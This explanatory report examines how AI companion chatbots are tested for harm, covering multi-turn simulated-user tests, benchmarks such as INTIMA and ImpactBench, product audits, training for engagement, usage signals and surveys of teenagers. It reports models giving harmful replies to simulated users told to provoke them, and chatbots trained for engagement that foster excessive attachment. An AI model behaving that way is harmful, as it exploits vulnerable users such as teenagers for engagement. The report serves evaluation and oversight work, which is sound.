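A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a set age, mood and history. Liao and colleagues built 1,300 situations for simulated users and tested ten models as their companions. The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven. At seven turns, the share ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, so developers can reduce harmful replies.

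A longer test gives a model more chances to fail, so the rise does not show that the models behaved worse as the conversations went on. If every turn had carried an independent 9.8% risk of failure, 51% of the seven-turn conversations would have contained a failure. The simulated users were also instructed to provoke harmful replies, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Seven turns take a few minutes, while Dana used the assistant over eight weeks.

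Shorter tests take less work to run but reveal less. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) uses 368 prompts to test whether a model encourages companionship or keeps its distance. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) uses 100 prompts, some on excessive attachment, but each conversation lasts only one round.

Testing the finished product, with its instructions and memory, is better than testing the model alone. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika itself with simulated vulnerable users. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against the harms listed in a Canadian bill.

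A regulator that set a pass mark for such tests would have to defend its scoring. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the automated judge, but the ranking of the models changed with the weight given to each measure. An operator that failed could therefore fairly question the regulator's choice of weights.

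Auditors can examine a chatbot's training goals without reading users' conversations. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists training for engagement among the likely causes of harm, and notes that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly trained it for engagement. An auditor could ask what the operator rewarded in training, which versions it compared and why it chose the one it released. In a lawsuit, a document showing that the operator picked the clingier version because people stayed longer might persuade a jury more than any detector score. Neither the audits under California's SB 1119 nor China's required assessments expressly include a review of training goals.

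Usage data could reveal the compulsive return to a chatbot that the detectors missed. An operator could report how many users come back within ten minutes of saying goodbye, or chat past 2 am on most school nights, without anyone reading their messages. Simple counts of how often people use a chatbot are less informative. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reports that 20% of children who had ever used an AI companion or assistant did so at least daily, but that group includes any child who uses an assistant to check her spelling every evening.

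No operator's data will show what happens among a teenager's friends, so someone has to ask teenagers directly. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. According to SmarterArticles, roughly two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. This preference doesn't establish that they have lost friends, but no detector has measured even users' preferences about people outside the chat.

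Researchers could combine these sources if operators gave them access. They could recruit teenagers, with their own and their parents' consent, and ask them every month about their friends, their sleep and any attempts to cut down on using the chatbot. They could then link the answers to usage records and to scores for the chatbot's replies. Nguyen and colleagues call for studies of this kind to find out which signs are followed by harm. Companies already talk to researchers. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, reports on a Stanford workshop, organized with Anthropic, that included people from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. But to learn whether a warmer assistant causes teenagers to lose friends, researchers would also need an operator to assign the warm and plain versions at random, and an ethics board would have to decide whether to allow this with 16-year-olds.
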